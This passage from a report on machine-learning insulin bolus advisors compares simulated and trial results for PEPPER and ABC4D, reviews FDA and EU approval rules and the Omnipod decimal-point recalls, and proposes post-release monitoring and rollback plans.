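PEPPER's simulated gain came entirely from fewer lows. Time above 180 mg/dL rose from 11.8% to 13.0%. The trial participants could not have repeated this gain, because on the standard calculator they were low only 2.3% of the time. Their main problem was high glucose, which they had 38.6% of the time.

In simulation, the advisor cut time below range by 79% and increased time above range by 11%. The same relative changes in the trial would have lowered time below range by 1.8 points and raised time above range by 4.2, so time in range would have fallen by 2.4 points. This calculation is too crude to predict the trial's result, since people with so many highs probably need more insulin and a learning advisor can supply it. But it does show that the simulated gain of 9.6 points was not a forecast for the people in the trial.

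The PEPPER researchers suggest that participants' good control at the start may have limited the benefit, and *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* makes a similar argument about ceiling effects across several trials. This explanation is convincing for low glucose but not for high glucose, because PEPPER's participants spent far more than the recommended maximum of 25% of their time above 180 mg/dL, which left plenty of room for a better advisor to improve their control.

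Extra attention explains part of the gap between simulated and human comparators. In *Safety and Feasibility of the PEPPER Adaptive Bolus Advisor and Safety System*, the typical number of low-glucose episodes fell from 4.5 in the run-in to 2.0 with either treatment. Staff could adjust settings at a review visit in each phase, whereas the simulated comparator kept the same treatment for 90 days. Because both groups receive this attention, it reduces the difference between them only when staff correct a fault that the advisor would otherwise have found, such as a breakfast ratio that is plainly too low.

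### Fewer meals to learn from

In the PEPPER trial, the typical participant logged 4.0 meal doses a day. Of these, only 46% passed review, so the advisor had about 1.8 meals a day to learn from.

Simulated patients eat much more regularly than real ones. In a companion simulation of the ABC4D method, Pesl scheduled breakfast between 6 and 8 am, lunch between noon and 2 pm, and dinner between 8 and 10 pm, with no snacks. Under one of PEPPER's rules, the system does not learn from a meal if the person eats again within five hours. If mealtimes were spread evenly within Pesl's windows, that rule would reject only about one breakfast in eight, or about 4% of all meals, compared with the 54% rejected by the trial's full set of rules.

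Meals that the advisor cannot use would probably delay its learning rather than prevent it. The simulated PEPPER advisor settled after about two weeks. If it could use only 46% of meals, it would need about 30 days, which is still before day 57, the start of the period in which the trial measured glucose. The larger number of inputs could have slowed learning further, because each combination of inputs comes up less often.

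The trial offers one weak test of this explanation. The researchers found no significant correlation between the number of cases a participant had and their time in range (r = 0.371, p = 0.15). But those figures imply a sample of only about 16 or 17 people, and the correlation was in the direction the explanation predicts. This result can't settle the matter, partly because people who log many meals may also manage their diabetes better in other ways.

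Missing entries are a separate problem. Torrent-Fontbona and López removed 10% of the physical activity data in simulation, and time in range fell only slightly. Their software can detect a missing value and base the match on the remaining inputs. But in the trial, the app recorded "none" for alcohol, stress, fever and several other inputs unless the user entered something. If someone drank wine and didn't log it, the app would record "none" instead of a missing value, and the software could apply what it learned that evening to evenings without alcohol.

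Neither simulation, as published, includes late boluses or unrecorded meals. Both are common in daily life, but the PEPPER researchers don't report how often either happened, so their contribution to the gap is unknown.

### What the virtual patients leave out

Pesl describes a difference that the simulator could not reproduce. One participant ate two breakfasts in the same week with the same recorded carbohydrate and insulin dose, but the glucose curves differed noticeably. One rose late, perhaps because of what was in the meal or how it was prepared. An advisor that adjusts the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio after each of these breakfasts would be reacting to a difference whose cause may not be in its inputs.

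Besides exercise, the simulator left out illness and stress. For the companion study, the researchers scaled insulin up and down in standard daily patterns, with further changes from week to week. These regular patterns favour an advisor that stores separate settings for breakfast, lunch and dinner, because it is designed to detect them. Real people's needs may be less regular. The PEPPER researchers note that two participants worked shifts and may not have benefited from the learning.

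The PEPPER simulation included only small carbohydrate overcounts, the type of counting error that matters most for safety. The entered amount ranged from 70% to 110% of the true amount, so a 60 g meal could be overcounted by at most 6 g. For the person in the earlier examples, that overcount adds 0.6 U of insulin and lowers glucose by 27 mg/dL, a quarter of the effect of the 40% average overcount described above.

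Basal insulin mattered a great deal. Torrent-Fontbona and López first gave each virtual patient an optimised basal dose, then repeated the test with the simulator's default dose:

| Virtual patients | Average difference in basal dose | Time in range, optimised → default | Time below 70 mg/dL, optimised → default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9% | 84.0% → 79.1% | 3.0% → 6.8% |
| Adolescents | 15% | 67.8% → 64.4% | 4.8% → 8.5% |
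| Children | 53% | 64.3% → 53.8% | 7.3% → 16.2% |

A 9% difference in basal dose lowered the adults' time in range by 4.9 points, about half of the advisor's gain over the default treatment. The comparator would probably also have done worse with the default basal dose, but the researchers don't report that result. In the trial, staff reviewed each participant's basal dose at the start, and PEPPER could not change it afterwards. A 9% error in the basal dose seems quite possible in ordinary care, so this explanation deserves more attention.

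### When people change the dose

Virtual patients take every dose, while PEPPER's typical participant accepted 87% of its recommendations and ABC4D's accepted 78.7%. If people override at random and otherwise take the dose they would have taken anyway, the effect on the result is simple:

Expected gain = share accepted × gain with full acceptance

If PEPPER users accepted 87% of the advice and overrode the rest at random, the simulated gain of 9.6 points would fall to 8.4 (0.87 × 9.6). Acceptance would have to fall to 43% to reduce the gain to the 4.1 points in the trial, so random overrides explain only a small part of the difference between simulation and trial.

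Users are probably more likely to override doses that look unfamiliar. Suppose a learning advisor agrees with the standard calculator at eight meals out of ten, and the user accepts those eight doses and rejects the other two. Acceptance is 80%, but the advisor has changed no doses, so its measured effect is zero. The ABC4D results are partly consistent with this, since participants accepted 93.5% of the standard calculator's doses. But participants knew which calculator they were using, so they may have distrusted the new one whatever dose it gave.

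*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* suggests that ABC4D and PEPPER showed no significant benefit partly because they depended on users accepting their advice. But one trial in the same review suggests that people can still benefit from advice they are free to ignore, at least when their usual care adjusts doses too rarely. Nayak and colleagues tested a voice assistant that adjusted basal insulin for people with type 2 diabetes, who still had to take each dose themselves. After eight weeks, 81.3% had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25.0% under standard care. The assistant changed each person's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times for clinicians.

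People can also override a recommended dose by taking either more or less insulin. When PEPPER's typical participant rejected a dose, they took less insulin 59% of the time, so a substantial share of the changes were probably increases. The software then learned from the dose the person entered, so an override would distort the next revision unless the person recorded it accurately.

### When people accept the dose

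*Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* found, by contrast, that most people followed the advice. Twenty-five people aged 7 to 63 used an Omnipod 5 pump for two weeks with its automated mode off. In the first week, they entered a finger-prick reading into a standard calculator. In the second, they imported the CGM reading, and the calculator also adjusted the dose for the glucose trend.

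| Measure | Standard | CGM-informed | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL, four hours after a bolus | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.03 |
| Above 180 mg/dL, four hours after a bolus | 32.1% | 34.0% | 0.4 |
| Below 70 mg/dL, whole day | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.49 |
| Boluses taken as recommended, median | 89% | 91% | 0.6 |

Time with low glucose fell by about a minute and a half in each four-hour period after a bolus. Everyone in the study used the calculators in the same order, and the source of the glucose reading changed along with the formula, so even this small improvement may not be due to the glucose trend. Some of the researchers worked for Insulet, which makes the pump.

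People in the trial accepted trend-adjusted doses as readily as standard ones, but they had already used the system in another study, which may have made them more trusting than new users. Acceptance also varied widely around the median. A quarter of participants took no more than 73% of the CGM-informed doses unchanged, and another quarter took at least 98%.

High acceptance makes an advisor's effect easier to measure, but it also exposes people to more of its errors. Suppose an advisor recommends 2 U too much at one meal in 200. A person who eats three meals a day would see about 5.5 such recommendations a year. If they accepted 90% of all doses, right or wrong, they would inject about 4.9 of them. If they recognised and rejected half of the wrong doses but still accepted 90% of the rest, they would inject about 2.7. Their overall acceptance rate would be nearly the same in both cases because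 the errors are so rare.

An evaluator can safely measure how often people notice a wrong dose. Volunteers could use a copy of the app that isn't connected to any insulin and decide whether to accept the dose it suggests for each ordinary meal. A few of the doses would be dangerously wrong. If the product relies on clinicians to review doses, they should take the same test. In a hospital trial covered by the October 2026 review, physicians adopted 98.9% of the software's recommendations, which could mean that the software was right nearly every time or that the physicians had stopped checking closely.

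At every meal in a real trial, the app should record the learning advisor's dose, the standard calculator's dose and the dose the person took. Researchers can then report how often people accepted the learning advisor's dose, counting only meals where the two recommendations differed by, say, 1 U or more. That rate shows whether the trial really tested the learned advice.

### Predicting a trial before running it

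The PEPPER researchers cite the earlier simulation as validation of the advisor, but they don't compare its figures with the trial's. Without that comparison, developers can't tell what a new simulated gain is worth. *Personalized insulin adjustment with reinforcement learning*, for example, reports that an enhanced version of ABBA raised time in range by about 9.5% in simulation, close to PEPPER's gain. Halving the figure because PEPPER's gain roughly halved would be a guess based on one imprecise trial. A better approach is to make a forecast that the next trial can test:

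1. Fix the version of the software that the trial will use. Adjust the virtual patients until the standard calculator gives them about as many lows and highs as the people the trial will recruit. For PEPPER, this would have meant about 2% of the time low and 39% high.
2. Use records from the run-in to simulate behaviour as well as physiology. The simulation should include late and forgotten boluses, snacks, miscounted meals and overrides, and should apply the trial's own rules about which meals the software can learn from.
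3. Publish the forecast before anyone uses the advisor, with a range for each outcome. It should cover lows after boluses, the share of doses people accept and the number of usable meals, as well as time in range.
4. After the trial, compare the forecast with the result for each person.
5. Rerun the simulation with the behaviour recorded in the trial, replacing one assumption at a time. If the forecast moves close to the result when recorded overrides replace perfect acceptance, overrides are a likely cause of the gap. The order of these changes can affect the answer, so researchers should try more than one.

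The comparison for each person matters because a correct average can hide a dangerous error. Suppose the simulation predicts that time below 70 mg/dL will fall by 1 point for each of four people:

| Person | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 point | −3 points |
| B | −1 point | −2 points |
| C | −1 point | −1 point |
| D | −1 point | +2 points |

Although the average prediction is exactly right, person D spends an extra 29 minutes a day with low glucose. Some of the difference between the predictions and the outcomes will be due to chance, since anyone's glucose varies from month to month on the same treatment. Repeating one treatment for a second period would show how large this variation is, and so which forecast errors need another explanation.

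### What simulation can still rule out

Developers can learn more from a bad simulation result than from a good one. Virtual patients in these studies took every dose, followed fairly regular patterns and seldom overestimated the carbohydrates in their meals by much. A design that causes many episodes of low blood sugar under such easy conditions will probably cause them in people too, unless the test was unfair.

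In the PEPPER simulation, virtual children on the default basal dose spent 16.2% of their time below 70 mg/dL, nearly four hours a day. With an optimised dose, they still spent 7.3% of their time below that level, almost twice the consensus limit for adults. The default treatment was no safer, at 14.9%, and the rerun of the ABC4D method was worse, at 17.7%. Even so, the PEPPER results are a good reason not to give this version to children without further work.

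Simulation can also help choose between versions of an advisor. In Pesl's companion study, virtual adults' glucose was in range 75.2% of the time without adjustment. With a method that adjusted a single set of settings for all meals, time in range was 71.8% by the fourth month, though the fall could be chance (p = 0.52). With separate settings for different kinds of meal, it rose to 81.9%. The comparison was enough to decide which version was worth a trial, without anyone having to inject a dose.

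Suppose 20 of 100 proposed designs are unsafe, and researchers use simulation to rule out 15 of those along with 8 safe ones. Of the 77 designs left, 5 are unsafe (about 6%, down from 20%). This screening would spare many volunteers from harm, but a trial of any remaining design would still need close supervision.

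## Approval, and monitoring after release

Before selling a bolus advisor in the United States, a maker has to satisfy the FDA. In the European Union, most medical software has to satisfy a notified body, which is an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Neither system sets a maximum rate of low blood sugar episodes, so the quality of the safety evidence depends heavily on what the maker offers and what the reviewer accepts.

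### What the FDA asks for

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest. In 2017, DreaMed Diabetes asked the FDA to put its insulin software, Advisor Pro, in a lower class. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) put Advisor Pro in class II and created a category for software that uses glucose and other data to recommend changes to insulin treatment. Companies that later make software of this type can use the easier 510(k) route, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

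The order names extreme or mistaken dose changes as a risk and sets special controls, the conditions for staying in class II. The maker must:

- state what data the software needs, over what period and how many data points
- explain how it generates its recommendations
- provide "robust data" that the recommendations are clinically valid
- justify how accurate the CGM and other data sources have to be
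- protect the data from corruption and tampering
- show that users understand the recommendations
- reduce dosing errors, and the risk from any that remain, to a "clinically acceptable level"

The label must name the compatible insulins and describe the software's limitations, such as problems after a change of time zone. The category excludes software for automated dosing, and the FDA has a separate class for automated glycaemic controllers.

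The order doesn't define "robust" or "clinically acceptable", and it doesn't require a randomised trial. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a clearance how many people used the software or how many had low blood sugar.

The same category includes calculators that use CGM readings. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* record lists five clearances for these: three for Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, and one each for Dexcom and Welldoc. Simple calculators that work from numbers the user types can fall under a different regulation. When DreaMed added one, the FDA filed it under a regulation for lung-function calculators, which does not include the special controls above.

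### What the cleared products adjust

DreaMed's products are the clearest examples of cleared software that calculates insulin settings or doses from a patient's own data. The FDA's summaries describe Advisor Pro's method only as "algorithmic", so it may not use machine learning.

| Product | Patients | What it adjusts | Clinician's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor Pro, 2020 | Type 1, on pumps | Basal rate, carbohydrate ratio and correction factor | Required |
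| Advisor Pro Platform, 2021 | Adds people with type 1 or type 2 who inject | For injections, the basal plan and either the ratio and correction factor or a sliding scale (a list of doses by glucose level) | Required |
| MODI, 2026 | Adults with type 2 who inject | Insulin doses, in units | Not required |

According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the 2020 version, Advisor Pro can also recommend changes to the assumed duration of insulin action and to the glucose target.

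For the 2021 version, DreaMed compared the software with 36 experts, using records from 17 people with type 1 diabetes and 15 with type 2. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA documents, the software agreed with the experts on the direction of each change about as well as they agreed with one another. This is weak evidence about the size of a dose. If an expert lowered a ratio from 10 to 9.5 g per unit and the software lowered it to 7, they would agree on the direction, but for a 60 g meal the expert's setting would give 6.3 U and the software's 8.6 U. For the person in the earlier examples, the extra insulin would lower glucose by about 100 mg/dL. A clinician has to approve each change, which makes such an error less likely to reach a patient.

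MODI, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, removes that check. It uses CGM data and the injections a patient logs, and it covers basal insulin with or without mealtime doses (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*). No physician has to choose the initial settings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*. The patient still gives each injection. MODI's clearance covers only type 2 diabetes, so none of the three products may change a type 1 patient's treatment without a clinician.

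Medtronic's MiniMed Go app does cover type 1 diabetes. ConsultantLive's *FDA Clears MiniMed Go Smart MDI App for Adults and Children* describes how it connects an insulin pen to a glucose sensor and warns of missed doses. Neither function requires the app to learn a dose.

### Updating a model after clearance

A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new filing. Innolitics' *QCC · Insulin Pump Therapy Adjustment Calculator For Healthcare Professionals* lists five filings by DreaMed for Advisor Pro and its successors from 2018 to 2023. The 2020 filing removed an upper age limit of 65, and the 2021 filing added support for insulin injections. This process would be slow for a company that retrains a model every few months.

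A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a version from December 2024.

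For a bolus advisor that forecasts glucose, a plan might look like this:

1. **Change:** Retrain the forecaster twice a year on new records. The inputs, the intended patients and the limits on the dose stay the same.
2. **Method:** Run the old and new versions on the same virtual patients, with overcounted meals and missing doses. Release the new version only if it causes no more lows below 54 mg/dL in any age group and predicts the right size of effect for an extra unit of insulin.
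3. **Effects:** State who could be worse off, such as people who need very little insulin, and how the maker would detect it and restore the old version.

The maker should test each update on new virtual patients. If it tests 20 candidate models on the same patients and keeps the best, part of that model's measured advantage will be due to chance.

The plan covers changes to the product, not the adjustments the product makes in normal use. An advisor that lowers one person's ratio from 10 to 9.5 by a fixed rule is working as cleared, but the maker changes the product if it raises the weekly limit on such adjustments from 20% to 30%. The distinction is less clear for a neural network that retrains itself on each patient's data, and a maker should settle it with the FDA before release.

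### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The Hedia Diabetes Assistant, a bolus calculator app, is class IIb. An insulin overdose can kill, so a literal reading of the regulation could put the app in class III. Its class therefore depends on how the maker and the notified body judge the risk.

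In December 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for this rule. The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key terms such as "inform" and "drive" would remain open to interpretation. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, little is likely to change in practice, because almost all medical software would still be class IIa or higher.

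The maker also has to write a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the device is safe and works, and keep updating it with data from real use. For a class IIb device, the maker must update a safety report at least once a year. The evaluation can rely on data from another device if the two are equivalent, but equivalence is difficult to show for learning advisors, because two with the same inputs and purpose may still recommend different doses for the same meal, such as 5 U and 7 U.

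The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, explains that an AI product covered by medical device law is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment. Devices in class IIa and above need one, so a learning advisor will almost certainly be high-risk. A calculator with a fixed formula probably isn't AI under the Act. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties for these high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy.

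These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July 2026, and the law firm CMS gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year after the original date. The Commission had also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz. The question of an exemption may return, because Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that a pending revision of the device rules could make those rules the primary framework.

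### Unsafe apps

Many dose calculators have reached users without any of these checks. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) examined all 46 English-language insulin calculators they could find in the UK's Apple and Android app stores in August 2013. None appeared to have completed even basic registration as a medical device. The apps used simple arithmetic, and only one met all the researchers' criteria.

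| Problem | Apps affected |
|---|---|
| Accepted implausible numbers, such as negative values, in at least one field | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| Left the user to allow for insulin on board | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Could recommend a wrong dose from correct inputs | 31 of 46 (67%) |
| Calculated a dose with a value missing | 27 of 46 (59%) |
| Used ambiguous terms | 22 of 46 (48%) |
| Treated a missing glucose reading as zero | 13 of 46 (28%) |

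Only two apps limited the dose. Six didn't reduce a meal dose when glucose was below target. If the person in the earlier examples ate 60 g of carbohydrate with a glucose of 65 mg/dL, they would need 5 U, but one of these six apps would recommend 6 U and leave their glucose at 65 mg/dL.

Two apps converted glucose from mmol/L to mg/dL when they shouldn't have. The example person's glucose is 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL), their target is 6.1 mmol/L and their correction factor is 2.5 mmol/L per unit, so the right correction is (11.1 − 6.1) ÷ 2.5 = 2 U. An app that converted the glucose values but not the correction factor would divide the difference of 90 mg/dL by 2.5 and calculate 36 U.

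Paid apps were no safer than free ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between Apple and Android apps. When they checked the stores again in October 2014, 41 of the 46 apps were still available. Developers had updated 18 of them but fixed only one of the known problems. The Android versions alone had at least 105,000 downloads.

The earlier survey didn't measure harm, and its counts don't describe today's apps. Users have reported similar faults since. In *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, a survey of people with diabetes on social media, 29 of the 120 respondents with type 1 who used an app to calculate doses reported seeing wrong results. People who had experienced problems may have been more likely to answer.

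### Recalls over a decimal point

Regulated products can have equally basic faults. In 2023, the Android app for the Omnipod 5 pump ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first. According to FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, ".2" could become 2 U and ".20" could become 20 U. The confirmation screen showed the wrong number, but if the user didn't notice it, the pump delivered 10 to 100 times the intended dose.

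The faulty versions had been available since April. Insulet notified customers on 30 November, released a corrected version on 7 December and blocked the faulty ones after 20 December. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the US, with two reported injuries and no deaths. The FDA put it in Class I, its most serious category. In the UK, the same fault affected the controller that Insulet supplied with the pump, according to Insulet's *Field Safety Notification* (2023).

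A dose of 2 U instead of 0.2 U adds 1.8 U of insulin, which would lower the example person's glucose by 81 mg/dL. A dose of 20 U instead of 0.2 U could be fatal. The error did not involve machine learning, but even the 1.8 U surplus is larger than one bad weekly update in the ABC4D pilot could have caused, which was at most 1.5 U for a 60 g meal.

A similar fault appeared in the iPhone app in 2025. According to ItsRecalled's *Insulet Corporation recalls Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System, iOS Application*, the app didn't recognise a comma as a decimal separator, a problem if users changed their phone's regional settings. An entry of 0.1 U could become 1 U, and about 80,000 people were using the app, according to RecallCheck. This was a Class II recall, one level less serious than the 2023 recall.

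A warning when the typed dose is more than twice the recommended one would catch many of these errors. A maximum dose limit would miss most of them, because 2 U is an ordinary bolus. Evaluators should also test number entry, including "0.2", ".2", ".20" and "0,2", on every supported phone system, language and region, and repeat the tests after each update.

Finding past faults requires searching more than one FDA device category. The FDA's record for CGM-informed calculators lists two hypoglycaemia events from 2022 and two Insulet recalls from 2025. It omits the 2023 recall of the Omnipod 5 app, which the agency filed under insulin pumps (*Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App*, 2024).

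### The Hedia study

After release, makers can study far more people than a trial can recruit. Pedersen and colleagues, some of whom worked for Hedia, analysed 1,342 adults with type 1 diabetes who began using Hedia's calculator between 2019 and 2021. The calculator applies the standard formula with personal settings and reduces the dose for exercise. The researchers selected these adults from 7,676 new users, including only people who had made at least five entries in their first week.

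| Measure | First week | Week 12 | Week 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with data for LBGI and HBGI | 1,342 | 549 | 458 |
| Average LBGI | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Average HBGI | 8.14 | 7.98 | No significant change from week 12 |
| High risk of lows (LBGI above 5) | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| High risk of highs (HBGI above 9) | 49.9% | 51.1% | 56.3% |

LBGI, the index of low-glucose risk, fell by 17% over 12 weeks (p < 0.001). The further fall by week 25 could be chance (p = 0.107). Average LBGI was already in the minimal-risk band, so the benefit for a typical user would be small even if the calculator caused the whole fall.

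The study can't show that it did, because it had no control group. This leaves at least three other explanations.

The first is drop-out. By week 12, 59% of the users had no data. About 48 people were at high risk of lows in the first week, and about 8 were at week 12. If 40 of the 48 had stopped using the app and the other 8 had stayed at high risk, the percentage at high risk would have fallen from 3.6% to 1.4% without anyone improving. The researchers' statistical model can adjust for drop-out that earlier readings predict, but not for people who left because of lows they never recorded.

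Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. People may start using a calculator after a bad spell and improve anyway. The effect is probably strongest in the 335 users whom the researchers singled out because their estimated HbA1c was at least 8% in the first week. By week 12 their estimated HbA1c had fallen by 1.1 points and their LBGI had risen by 31%. Anyone selected during a week of high glucose is likely to have lower glucose later, and so more risk of lows. The calculator may also have contributed by recommending more insulin, which makes the rise in LBGI a warning worth following up. (The text gives a 32% fall in HBGI for this group, but the printed ratio, 1.68, would mean a rise. It is presumably a misprint for 0.68.)

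Selective logging could also explain the result, because the indices use only the readings people entered or synced. People need the app to calculate insulin but not to drink juice when they feel low, so they may leave some lows unlogged. Suppose someone logs 28 readings in a week, two of them 60 mg/dL and the rest at least 112.5 mg/dL. Their LBGI is 2 × 13.6 ÷ 28 = 0.97. If a later week is identical but they don't log one of the lows, their LBGI is 13.6 ÷ 27 = 0.50. That is a fall of nearly half, much larger than the 17% fall in the study.

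### A monitoring plan

A maker can avoid much of this uncertainty by collecting CGM data automatically and releasing each update to a random half of its users first, with their consent. The other half stays on the old version as the control group. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a maker should set its own before release.

**Lows after a bolus.** The main measure should be the share of recommended boluses followed by a reading below 54 mg/dL within four hours. This window is shorter than the five hours suggested for trials because in daily life another meal and bolus often come sooner. The maker should count boluses without CGM data separately, since treating them as safe would hide lows.

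This measure can detect a faulty update quickly when there are many users. Suppose such a low follows 1% of boluses with the old version and 1.5% with a faulty update. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 7,700 boluses on each version. With 500 users in each group taking three boluses a day, that is about five days. It would take somewhat longer in practice, because one person's boluses are not independent. With the same groups, detecting the doubling of severe lows in the earlier trial example would take about 24 weeks.

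**Drift in settings.** The maker should compare each person's learned settings with the last ones a clinician approved, and also track the average across all users. If an update moved everyone's carbohydrate ratio from 10 to 9.5 g per unit, no individual change would look alarming, but each 60 g meal would get 0.3 U more insulin, enough to lower the example person's glucose by 14 mg/dL.

The maker should track results by subgroup, because the overall rate can hide harm to a small group. If the share of boluses followed by a low tripled from 1% to 3% in 2% of users, the overall rate would rise only to 1.04%. Groups to track include children, people who need little insulin, people with earlier severe lows, and users of each phone system and region. The maker should also look for people using the advisor outside its approved use, such as those who have recently changed insulin. Checking 20 independent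 groups at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the maker should investigate a single signal before rolling back the software, unless the harm is severe.

**Triggers for rollback.** The team needs to know in advance who can withdraw an update and when:

| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| Software gives a dose that its own rules forbid | Stop dose calculations on that version at once |
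| Severe low within four hours of a recommended bolus | Pause learning for that person and review the case within a day |
| Lows below 54 mg/dL at least 1.5 times as common on the new version, and unlikely to be chance | Return everyone to the old version |
| A person's ratio more than 20% from the approved value | Stop further changes until a clinician reviews it |

Rolling back a faulty version has to restore the person's settings as well as the software. If the faulty version lowered someone's carbohydrate ratio from 10 to 8 g per unit, restoring only the old program would still give them 7.5 U for a 60 g meal instead of 6 U. The safest default is usually the last settings a clinician approved, but the person's needs may have changed since then, so someone should check that those settings still fit.

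For every recommendation, the app should save the inputs and where each came from, the time, the insulin on board, the settings, the model version, the dose before and after any safety limit, and the dose the person took. If the advisor learns on the phone, the app should also save the state of the model at that moment. Someone investigating a reported incident can then run the same version on the same inputs and check that it gives the same dose.

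The app should also save exactly what the user typed. In the Omnipod case, an investigator who could see only the number the software stored would find a request for 2 U and probably blame the user, but could identify the fault if the log also included the typed ".2".
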